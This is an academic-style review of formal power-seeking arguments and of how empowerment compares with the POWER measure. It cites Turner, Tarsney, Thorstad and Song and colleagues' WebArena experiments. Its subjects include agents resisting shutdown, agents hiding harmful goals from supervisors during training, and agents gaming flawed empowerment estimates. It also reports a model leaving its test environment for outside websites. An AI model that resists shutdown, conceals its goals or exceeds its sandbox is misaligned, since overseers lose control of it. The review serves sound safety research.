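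In an exchange with Krakovna, Turner objected that trained networks do not learn goals as if by drawing at random from all the goals compatible with their training. He cited an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent tended to go to the top right and then look for cheese, as Turner had predicted from what training had rewarded. A vast number of goals unrelated to cheese or the top-right corner would also have fitted the training, such as reaching the bottom-left square in new mazes, so we would not expect an agent that had picked a compatible goal at random to go to the top right.

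Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and said the result was not about language models. She argued that the set could still help predict power-seeking, even if it could not predict which goal an agent would learn, because power would probably also be useful for the motivations Turner described. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, since the count depends on treating the goals as equally likely.

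Turner also wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He still expected instrumental convergence from agents that pursue goals, but he thought Krakovna and Kramar had not given a valid argument for it. Elsewhere he has called it a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. He also thinks the work on retargetability is more likely to apply to real agents.

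### Power as a set of lotteries

Most power-seeking theorems assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards, or that its designers trained it to do so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) avoids this assumption by using decision trees, which contain choices, chance events and final outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and chooses whatever gives it the highest utility on average.

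A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a lottery set contains all the lotteries that an agent can bring about from a given position. If we treat the final places in the hub example as outcomes, the lottery set at Off contains only one lottery, which is ending at Off with certainty. At Hub, the agent can choose its final place or pick one at random, so its lottery set contains every distribution over Hub and the three rooms. Tarsney's basic idea is that an agent has more power if its lottery set is larger, and he considers four ways to make this precise.

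He tests each measure of power on a random agent, which represents our ignorance about what an agent wants. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A measure is weakly convergent if, in a choice between two positions, a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the one with more power. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose that position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

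| Measure | One position has more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its lottery set contains the other's and at least one more lottery | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lottery set lies entirely inside its own, without touching the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes of the other position | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes of the other position | Strict |

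When the larger set of lotteries contains the smaller one, having more power is at least harmless, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. Some agents will want one of the additional lotteries, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. Others will have no use for them, so convergence on the larger set isn't absolute.

Interiority requires an improvement in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can make any one of them 50% likely, leaving 25% for each of the others. With more money, it could make its chosen outcome 80% likely, leaving 10% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would prefer to have the money and would take some risk to get it. An agent with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others would accept up to a 37.5% risk of losing all chance of its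 preferred outcome, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

In the hub example, inclusion does not favour Hub over Off, because an agent at Hub can no longer bring about Off. Permuted inclusion does favour Hub, because relabelling Off as room X puts the only lottery at Off inside the set at Hub. Permuted inclusion guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go to Hub, although in this case it is more likely. If Hub had a switch that led to Off, inclusion would apply and guarantee the stronger result. Tarsney similarly argues that if an agent that survives could bring about whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, its lottery set when alive includes the one it would have when dead.

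Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because the additional lotteries may be useless to an agent that would have chosen the other branch without them. In Tarsney's example, the first branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's lottery into one of the second branch's options, so the second branch has more power by this measure. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first branch, an agent with the opposite preference will take the second, and the two preferences are equally likely.

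### Why many choices stay unranked

Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so all four measures may fail to rank them. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and be convergent, even if "more power" implies only a strict tendency and equal power implies equal likelihood.

His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/3 for each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other three prefers the first position, where ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with at most 5/6 in the second. An agent with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest has the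 opposite preference, because it gets 1/2 by promoting the good outcome and only 1/3 by ruling out a bad one.

Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". We can't tell which position a random agent is likely to prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common. A researcher could invent a score that ranks all positions, but without information about likely goals, it would sometimes fail to predict which position the agent chooses.

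An agent's choice is easier to predict when one of the positions offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximizes expected utility, no other position is better, and most are worse. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example with four outcomes, suppose an agent could give any outcome a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.97, far more than in either of the original positions. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, which is more than 5/6 but slightly less than the 1 it gets by ruling out the bad outcome. So an agent with good prospects may have no reason to seek even near-absolute power, especially if seeking it has drawbacks.

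For this reason, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will help us predict an agent's behaviour if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may help much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and pursuing power is risky.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking power

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it supports the wrong premise. The theorems support the claim that agents would resist shutdown, but arguments for catastrophe depend on the stronger claim that agents would disempower humanity. Thorstad calls substituting the weaker claim for the stronger one premise shifting. If an agent were already trying to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown would matter because they couldn't easily stop it, but that resistance is not evidence that the agent would try. His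 objections concern the original theorems, though he also examines both extensions and expects many of the objections to apply to the later theorems.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that agents tend to favour keeping options open, but he denies that this gives them a general reason to disempower people. Disempowering people could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options available is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. For example, someone may keep a savings account open without hiring guards for the bank. Gallow argues that showing agents would seek power in a harmful sense requires more substantial assumptions about what they want.

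He also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, such as defining it as the ability to pursue our ends effectively without sacrificing anything. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are mathematically elementary, but replies that they still imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

The best reply to premise shifting is that avoiding shutdown and seeking power often go together. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that a power-seeking AI will avoid shutdown under nearly every definition of power, because it has no power if it can't act. An agent that never resists shutdown would therefore pass an important test for not seeking power. But resisting shutdown doesn't show that an agent seeks power, since it may only want to finish a small task.

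The extensions do not close this gap. Krakovna and Kramar prove a result about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli describe the claim that agents would take power from humanity as speculation. Tarsney comes closer by showing why near-absolute power would attract agents with many different goals, but he points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all have absolute power over it because each would accept any topping another suggested. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves a formal treatment to future work. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against the proofs on their own. To answer it, we would need a further argument that an agent's goals conflict with ours and that it would gain enough by overpowering us.

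### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad also objects that designers could exploit the counting argument to make agents harmless. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two of its states in one step, but each state is only a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of all the options elsewhere, so the theorems favour entering it.

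This has the same effect as giving Off several switched-off states. In the hub example, a Dreamland of five states is enough to outnumber Hub and the three rooms. If rewards are independent and uniform, a very patient agent enters Dreamland with probability 5/9.

Thorstad argues that both possible responses cause problems. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by giving agents this option. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown also relied on counting.

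One objection to the proposal for making agents safe is that Dreamland works only because nothing outside can disturb it. A real machine would need electricity to keep counting sheep, and people might still want to switch it off. The machine could then have the same reason to protect itself as Omohundro's chess robot. Designers would also have to make the agent care about differences between the states in Dreamland, because those differences are why agents with so many different goals would prefer to be there.

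A better reply to the problem of counting is to consider only plausible goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible, and the definition of retargetability also allows this. Suppose we consider only reward functions that give all five states in Dreamland the same reward. Swapping one of those states' rewards with room X's would break this rule, so we can no longer use the swap to show that Dreamland is favoured.

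However, this restriction also removes most of the swaps needed to show that agents avoid Dreamland. We can restore the swaps by letting the parameter describe features of a situation instead of individual states, just as the parameter in *Montezuma's Revenge* describes types of item. If an agent's goal assigns a single value to being in Dreamland, Dreamland counts once, however many states it has. Hub and the three rooms then outnumber Dreamland four to one, as they did Off.

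This version answers the Dreamland problem, but it requires knowing which differences matter to the agent, and that cannot be determined from the layout of the environment. Tarsney's approach has the same limitation, because the size of Dreamland's lottery set depends on whether its states count as different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not help, since it assumes that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas an agent in Dreamland can collect rewards forever. Thorstad is therefore right that the number of states alone is not enough to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

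### Whether permuted goals matter

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goals it has, and rearranged versions do not influence it. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values produces someone who would rather rob her, but this does not make Thorstad any more likely to do it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most permutations favour a crime, and he still would not be more likely to commit one.

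The count matters only if an agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted goals. Thorstad suggests that this is the most natural reading of the theorems. On this reading, if an agent accepts shutdown while most permuted versions of it would not, we were lucky and should expect less luck with other agents. But he thinks that an intelligent agent with reasonable training would not acquire permuted goals by accident, just as most people do not come to value robbery by accident.

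To support this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can recognize when an instruction leaves out something important, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, because the model only had to answer a question.

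Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection. If two goals differ only in situations that never came up during an agent's training, we can't tell from its training record which one it has learned. Such permuted goals are therefore compatible with the training, unlike a taste for robbery in someone whose upbringing discouraged it. But compatible goals aren't necessarily equally likely, because some are much easier to learn than others from the same experience, as the agent in the cheese mazes illustrates.

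*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers another reply, which does not rely on permutations. It argues that training could reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals might behave well because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, and training would strengthen those goals. This explains how harmful goals could survive training, which the theorems do not. However, the agent must already have such goals and understand its situation well enough to hide them, so the argument needs separate evidence about how often this happens.

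Tarsney defends treating an agent's goals as random to represent ignorance about them, and says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that real agents' goals are close to random, and he allows that these agents could be predictably averse to seeking power. What we know about an agent's training should therefore raise or lower our estimate of how likely it is to seek power.

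*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile this behaviour is. This is closer to Thorstad's question about whether an agent could easily have been different, because it concerns changes to a particular agent rather than the number of ways to rearrange its goals.

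## When do empowerment and POWER disagree?

Empowerment and POWER both measure what an agent could do from a given position, and we can calculate both without knowing the agent's goal. They rank positions in the same order in many simple cases, but when they don't, an agent trained to find empowered states may miss the states with the most POWER. The rankings usually differ because empowerment depends on how many distinct outcomes the agent can reliably choose between, while POWER depends on how much reward it can get.

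### Where the measures agree

A single choice is the easiest case to compare. An agent picks one lottery $l$ from a set $L$, the lottery determines its final state $s$, and the agent stays there forever. Its empowerment is

$$C(L) = \max_{p}\sum_{l} p(l)\sum_s l(s)\log_2\frac{l(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(l)$ is the probability of picking lottery $l$ and $q(s)$ is the resulting overall probability of state $s$. Its POWER, at any discount rate, is

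$$P(L) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\max_{l \in L}\sum_s l(s)R(s)\right]$$

Adding lotteries to $L$ can't lower empowerment or POWER. For empowerment, the agent can give the new lotteries a probability of zero, so it can still reach every value it could before. For POWER, Tarsney's proofs use the fact that adding options never makes the agent's best option worse, whatever its goal. Since this holds for every goal, it also holds on average.

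Relabelling the states changes neither measure if the reward distribution is symmetric across states. So if one lottery set contains a relabelled copy of another (Tarsney's permuted inclusion), the first has at least as much empowerment and POWER as the second. The two measures can therefore rank two positions in opposite orders only if neither position's lottery set contains a relabelled copy of the other's.

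Both measures also ignore outcomes that the agent can't influence. Suppose a power cut will cancel dinner with probability 0.1, whatever the agent cooks. The term for the power cut in the empowerment formula is $0.1\log_2(0.1/0.1) = 0$. In the formula for POWER, the power cut adds the same amount to the value of every dish, so it never changes which dish is best. An agent whose options all lead to the same lottery has 0 bits of empowerment, and its POWER is the average reward, which is 1/2 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

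When every choice has a deterministic outcome, empowerment and POWER always give the same ranking. An agent that can pick any of $k$ final states has $\log_2 k$ bits of empowerment and, with independent uniform rewards, a POWER of $k/(k+1)$. Both numbers rise with $k$.

The hub example is slightly harder because it has two steps. Both measures rank Hub above the three rooms and Off. Hub has more empowerment than Start only at a horizon of one step, and more POWER than Start only at discount rates below about 0.86. On both measures, Start's extra option of going to Off makes it the better position only for an agent that looks far enough ahead. But a horizon ignores everything after a fixed number of steps, while a discount rate gradually reduces the weight of later steps, so one can't be converted exactly into the other.

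### Turner and colleagues' counterexamples

Turner and colleagues start from this difference in the appendix where they compare the two measures. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and doesn't account for how much the agent discounts the future. They then describe environments in which empowerment gives counterintuitive results.

In one of them, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is even or odd. The same happens in a simple building where an agent stands on a landing with a room on each side. From the landing it must enter one of the rooms, and from either room it must return to the landing. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment at the landing is 1 bit. After an even number of steps it must be back on the landing, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore has no limit as the horizon grows. In either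 room the pattern is reversed, so adding one step to the horizon reverses the ranking of the landing and the rooms.

POWER avoids this problem because it adds up the rewards from all future steps. With independent uniform rewards, the agent collects the better room's reward (2/3 on average) at every odd step and the landing's reward (1/2 on average) at every even step. As the agent becomes more patient, its POWER approaches the midpoint of these averages, 7/12, whether it starts on the landing or in a room.

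Turner and colleagues' other example is a pair of states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control over what happens along the way. Suppose a traveller stops for lunch in one of two villages and then settles in one of four towns. On the first map, the northern village has roads only to the two northern towns, and the southern village only to the two southern towns. On the second map, both villages have roads to all four towns. On either map, the traveller can reach two places after one step and four after two or more, so empowerment is 1 bit for one step and 2 bits for any longer horizon. But a traveller who wants lunch in the north and a house in the south can have both only on the second map.

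With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, the traveller's POWER is about 0.69 on the first map and 0.73 on the second. This difference disappears as the traveller becomes very patient and cares only about the town, or very impatient and cares only about lunch.

Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases. It measures the capacity from the agent's actions to its whole trajectory, where the agent follows a fixed rule for what to do in each state. This version works for both examples above. The agent on the landing has two possible rules, always left or always right, so it has 1 bit at every horizon. The traveller has four possible journeys on the first map (2 bits) and eight on the second (3 bits). Without the restriction to fixed rules, the agent on the landing could choose a different room each time, and its capacity would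 still grow without limit, by 1 bit every two steps.

Turner and colleagues nevertheless consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because its definition uses optimal value. Their counterexamples give only weak support for this, since they disappear if empowerment is defined by counting trajectories instead of final states. But the two measures can also disagree about a single choice, where this change makes no difference because the trajectory and the final state are the same.

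### The switch and the dial

The following example was worked out for this comparison. An agent has one of two devices, a switch or a dial, and can use it once. The switch always sends the agent to whichever of two final states it chooses. The dial has four targets. The agent has an 80% chance of reaching the one it chooses, and is otherwise equally likely to land in any of the other three.

The switch gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of empowerment. For the dial, the best strategy for conveying information is to choose the four targets with equal probability, which makes all four final states equally likely and gives an outcome entropy of 2 bits. For someone who knows the chosen target, the remaining uncertainty is

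$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{15}\log_2\tfrac{1}{15} \approx 1.04 \text{ bits}$$

so the dial's empowerment is about 0.96 bits, slightly less than the switch's.

To compute POWER, suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With the switch, the agent gets the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With the dial, it aims at the best of four, which averages 0.8. The four rewards sum to 2 on average, so the other three average 0.4 each. The dial's POWER is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, which is more than the switch's 0.667.

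Changing the dial's accuracy shows how differently the two measures respond to errors.

| Device | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dial, 100% accurate | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Dial, 90% accurate | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| Dial, 80% accurate | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Dial, 67% accurate | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Dial, 25% accurate | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Switch | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A dial that misses one time in five has lost more than half of its empowerment, because an observer who sees the final state can no longer be sure which target the agent chose. The dial loses a smaller share of its POWER, because an agent with a goal still reaches its favourite state 80% of the time and gets some reward even when it misses. The switch has more empowerment when the dial is less than about 81% accurate, but more POWER only when the dial is less than about 67% accurate, so the measures disagree between these two figures.

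The result also depends on the reward distribution. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in exactly one of the six final states (two for the switch and four for the dial) and 0 in the others, and each state is equally likely to be the rewarded one. The dial then has a POWER of 0.53 and the switch 0.33. If the agent instead hates exactly one of the six states and is equally happy in all the others, the switch has a POWER of 1, because the agent can always avoid the bad state, and the dial has about 0.96. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent hard to please and the second easy to please. For easy-to-please agents, POWER gives the same ranking as empowerment.

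Noise can also lower POWER without affecting empowerment. In a light breeze, each move by the drone that flies in four directions might land it on either of two squares. The drone keeps its 2 bits of empowerment as long as no two moves can land it on the same square. If it stays where it lands and every square has its own independent reward, its POWER is 0.80 in still air and about 0.71 in the breeze, because it can no longer choose its exact square. The breeze makes no difference if the two squares each move might reach have the same reward.

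Even where the measures agree on every ranking, they can lead to different decisions about risk. Empowerment rises by 1 bit each time the number of reachable states doubles, whereas POWER with uniform rewards can never exceed 1. Suppose one door leads to a lobby from which an agent can reach eight final states. Another door leads, with equal probability, to a hall from which the agent can reach 1,024 final states or to a locked cell. The lobby has 3 bits of empowerment and the risky door averages 5 bits, so an agent that maximizes average empowerment will choose the risky door. The lobby's POWER is 0.89 and the risky door's average is 0.75, so an agent that maximizes average POWER will choose the lobby. The empowerment maximizer is more willing to risk losing all control for a chance at a huge number of options.

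### Mutual information and worst-case regret

Maximizing mutual information does, however, prepare an agent for unknown goals in one precise sense. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents that practise skills before they receive any task. The agent chooses its skills, or policies, to maximize the mutual information between the skill it is using and the states it visits. The maximum is a channel capacity, but with skills as the input instead of sequences of $n$ actions.

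Eysenbach and colleagues describe each policy by the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state, which we can write as a distribution $\rho$. After practising, the agent starts from some distribution $\rho$ and receives a reward function $R$. It then adapts to a new distribution $\rho'$, at a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Its regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. The main theorem states that

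$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{R}\,\min_{\rho'}\left[\text{regret}_R(\rho') + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)\right] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

where $Z$ is the skill and $S$ is a state that the agent visits. The left-hand side is the lowest total cost that an agent can guarantee if an adversary chooses its goal. The theorem also identifies the best starting point, which is the agent's average distribution over states when it picks skills in the way that maximizes mutual information.

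The adversary can make the rewards so large that any regret outweighs the penalty for adapting, so the agent has to switch completely to the best policy for the new goal. The total penalty is then the divergence between that policy and the starting point, and the adversary picks the goal whose best policy is farthest away. The agent's best starting point is therefore the one that minimizes the distance to the farthest policy. This minimum equals the channel capacity, a standard result in information theory.

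For a very patient agent at Hub, the best starting point is to give Hub and the three rooms a probability of 1/4 each. Adapting to any one of them then takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, which is Hub's empowerment. If the agent started with a probability of 0.7 for Hub and 0.1 for each room, the adversary would put all the reward in one room, and adapting to that room would take $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits.

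The theorem concerns which skills to practise in a given environment, not which states to seek, so it doesn't show that empowered states are good for achieving unknown goals. An agent in Off has a worst-case cost of zero, because it has only one possible future and nothing to adapt to. Regret compares an agent with the best it could do from where it is, so an agent with no options has zero regret. POWER is lower in Off because it averages the reward itself.

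The theorem also doesn't mean that the agent learns every useful skill. Eysenbach and colleagues show that each skill is the best policy for some reward function, but that there can't be more different skills than states, except in special cases. As many as $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ policies can each be best for some reward function. With four actions and ten states, that allows more than a million such policies but at most ten skills.

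A small example shows how a useful option can go unused. An agent has three options, which lead to three final states with these probabilities:

| Option | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The agent conveys the most information, 0.9 bits, by picking A and B half the time each and never picking C. C's results are too similar to the average of the other two, so using it would only make the agent's choices harder to recognize. But C is the best option for an agent that wants to end up in the middle. Removing C would leave empowerment unchanged but, with independent uniform rewards, would lower POWER from about 0.656 to 0.650. Adding an option that is best for some goals always raises POWER under this reward distribution, but it may not raise empowerment.

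The theorem's other main limitation, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is its idealized model of adaptation. It assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, without having to explore or work out which policy changes would have that effect. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024) finds that adapting to new tasks depends on skills being diverse and easy to separate, and that maximizing mutual information does not necessarily make them so.

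### Measuring language-model agents

Empowerment might track reward closely in practice, even if the two can differ in theory. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, using agents that read and write text. They wanted to measure an agent's general ability without writing a large set of tasks for it.

They measure effective empowerment under the agent's own policy, not channel capacity. At each step, they compare the agent's next action with the state at a random future time, where nearer times are more likely. This replaces the fixed horizon with a discount rate, which avoids the problem of odd and even horizons.

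The hypothesis has some theoretical support. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on AI assistants, which says that for discount rates close to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $J$ is the agent's average discounted reward across goals (with a bonus for varied actions), and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the agent picks better actions. So high effective empowerment guarantees some average reward, but low effective empowerment doesn't rule out a high reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it picks actions with higher expected reward more often. The hub example breaks the second assumption, since an agent in Off can't go anywhere else.

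To estimate effective empowerment from text, Song and colleagues use a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers. They then train networks to identify which observation followed the present one, in a batch that includes observations from other runs. The networks do this once with only the present observation and once with the agent's action too. If knowing the action makes the right observation easier to identify, the action had an influence. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Because the networks are imperfect, it can be negative, even though true mutual information never is.

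Song and colleagues first checked the estimator in two text games where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The estimated and direct values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical ordering of states. The estimator was less reliable when the researchers paraphrased the game's text. Its average barely changed in the grid, but in the Tower of Hanoi it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits. The true value was 0.295.

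In these games, effective empowerment rose and fell with average reward. When the researchers stopped telling the agents to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward dropped too. Letting agents remember more of their previous steps raised both effective empowerment and reward.

The evidence is weaker in more realistic settings. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward on three of the four sites, and no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which isn't statistically significant at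 the 5% level with so few data points. Correlations were lower still, at 0.16 or less, for measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was.

The choice of discounted reward also matters, because discounting favours agents that finish quickly. On the simulated version of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed only 5%, but o3 had the lower estimate of effective empowerment (0.39 bits compared with 0.42).

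In some of the failures, as with the switch and the dial, outcomes are easy to tell apart but not equally useful. In 40% of its runs on the simulated Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave its actions many distinguishable results and raised its estimated empowerment, but did not help it complete its tasks. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, small models invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages. Their estimated empowerment was higher than that of a larger model, although no model completed more than 7% of the tasks. In the airline tasks, where the models completed 28% to 34%, the larger models had higher estimates and higher rewards.

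Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to something important. They changed one of the websites so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had few invalid examples. So the measure can detect some of the moments when an agent gains control, without anyone listing them in advance. But the agent needed to log in to do its task, and Song and colleagues note that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

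These experiments compare different agents in the same environment. Empowerment defined as a channel capacity would be the same for all of them, and so would POWER, because both describe what an ideal agent could do with the available actions. The correlations therefore show that agents whose actions have more predictable influence sometimes earn more reward, but not that the states with the most empowerment also have the most POWER. To test that, researchers would have to calculate both measures for many states in the same environments and compare the rankings.

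## Does training on empowerment train an agent to seek power?

In one sense, training on empowerment does train an agent to seek power, because an agent that succeeds in maximizing its own empowerment seeks control as an end in itself. But it seeks control over whatever its designers chose to measure, and that control may be useless for anything else. Training can also produce an agent that earns high rewards without aiming at control.

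### When control is the reward

Much of the dispute over the power-seeking theorems concerns agents with unknown goals. Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent by counting rearranged versions of a goal, because the agent has only one of them. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also apply to a single known reward function, but even then the results describe only how many rearranged versions of that function favour an action.

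We don't need to count reward functions to predict what an agent rewarded for empowerment will do. Suppose that at every step in the hub example, an agent receives a reward equal to the one-step empowerment of its state, which is 2 at Hub, 1 at Start, and 0 in Off and the three rooms. The orbit of this reward function has 30 members, and 24 of them send a patient agent from Start to Hub. But we know this agent's actual rewards, and under them the best policy at every discount rate is to go to Hub and stay there, so objections to counting don't apply to this case.

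If agents instead have random rewards that are independent and uniform, 4 in 5 very patient agents go to Hub, but only 1 in 5 stays there. Most of these agents use their options, while the agent rewarded for empowerment keeps its options indefinitely, as a miser keeps money.

We could also reward an agent for the POWER of its state. It would go to Hub, where POWER is 0.8, and stay there, because POWER is only 0.5 in Off and the rooms. In this environment, training on empowerment and training on POWER lead to the same optimal behaviour. In others they can lead to different behaviour, as when an agent maximizing empowerment chooses the switch over the dial that is 80% accurate, although the dial has more POWER.

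The control that empowerment measures may be worth little to anyone but the agent. In Thorstad's Dreamland, an agent can do nothing but count sheep. If a Dreamland of five states replaces Off, the agent's empowerment there is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits, which is more than the 2 bits at Hub. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore always enters Dreamland, even though it loses all influence over the world outside. Among very patient agents with random rewards, 5 in 9 enter.

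Designers could prevent this by choosing sensors that give the same reading for every kind of sheep-counting. Empowerment depends only on differences the sensors detect, so Dreamland would then offer 0 bits and the agent would avoid it as it would avoid Off.

### A ceiling on control, but not on caution

Empowerment has an upper limit. At a horizon of one step, an agent with 17 actions can have at most $\log_2 17$, or about 4.09, bits of empowerment. Once every action has a recognizably different result, extra resources can't increase it. The agent also gains no empowerment from effects that occur after its horizon. An agent maximizing empowerment may therefore have no use for the vast resources that feature in many arguments about power-seeking.

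The ceiling does not limit how hard the agent will work to keep the control it has. Similarly, Bostrom's paperclip maker still had a reason to keep checking that it had met its goal, even when the goal was modest. Suppose an agent at Hub uses a discount rate of 0.99 and expects to stay there forever. Its 2 bits per step add up to a discounted total of 200 bits. If there is instead a 2% chance at every step that someone will switch it off permanently before its action takes effect, its empowerment falls only slightly, to 1.96 bits, but its expected discounted total falls to about 66 bits.

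If the agent could move to a safe place with only two options, its empowerment there would be 1 bit per step, for a total of 100 bits. An agent that maximizes its long-term total would give up half its options to be safe from shutdown. An agent that follows the one-step rule would stay at Hub, because 1.96 bits is more than 1. How strongly training on empowerment favours self-protection therefore depends on whether the agent maximizes the empowerment of its next state or its total empowerment over time.

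The choice of sensors may also affect behaviour when nobody is threatening the agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* compares its simulated flock with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent tried to keep open as many different future views of its neighbours as possible. The 2019 flock stayed together and flew in the same direction. In the newer simulation, where agents maximized their own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. The paper uses this contrast to argue that the choice of sensors matters, but the models also differ in other ways, such as how agents move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors.

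### Rewards that only resemble empowerment

In practice, most agents receive an estimate of empowerment, and a bad estimate may reward something else. Belikov describes how this can happen when a network learns to tell real outcomes from substitutes. To measure control, the substitutes must be outcomes that could have followed from the same state. If researchers instead shuffle the outcomes of a whole batch of experience, the network measures

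$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\mid S)$$

The first term on the right is how well the present state predicts the next one, whatever the agent does. The second is the influence of the action. Suppose a batch comes in equal parts from Off and the three rooms. The agent has no control in any of them, but each state perfectly predicts the next, so the estimate is 2 bits, the same as the true empowerment of Hub. Belikov warns that an agent trained on this reward may visit just a few states that are easy to predict. Song and colleagues avoid the problem in their work on language-model agents by making a second estimate without the action and subtracting it from the first.

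An accurate estimate may also reward an agent for using its options instead of keeping them. This happens when the reward is the information that the agent's choices actually convey. Under the best policy for this reward at a discount rate of 0.9, about 7% of agents that start at Hub are still there after ten steps, and every agent eventually ends up in a room where it has no control.

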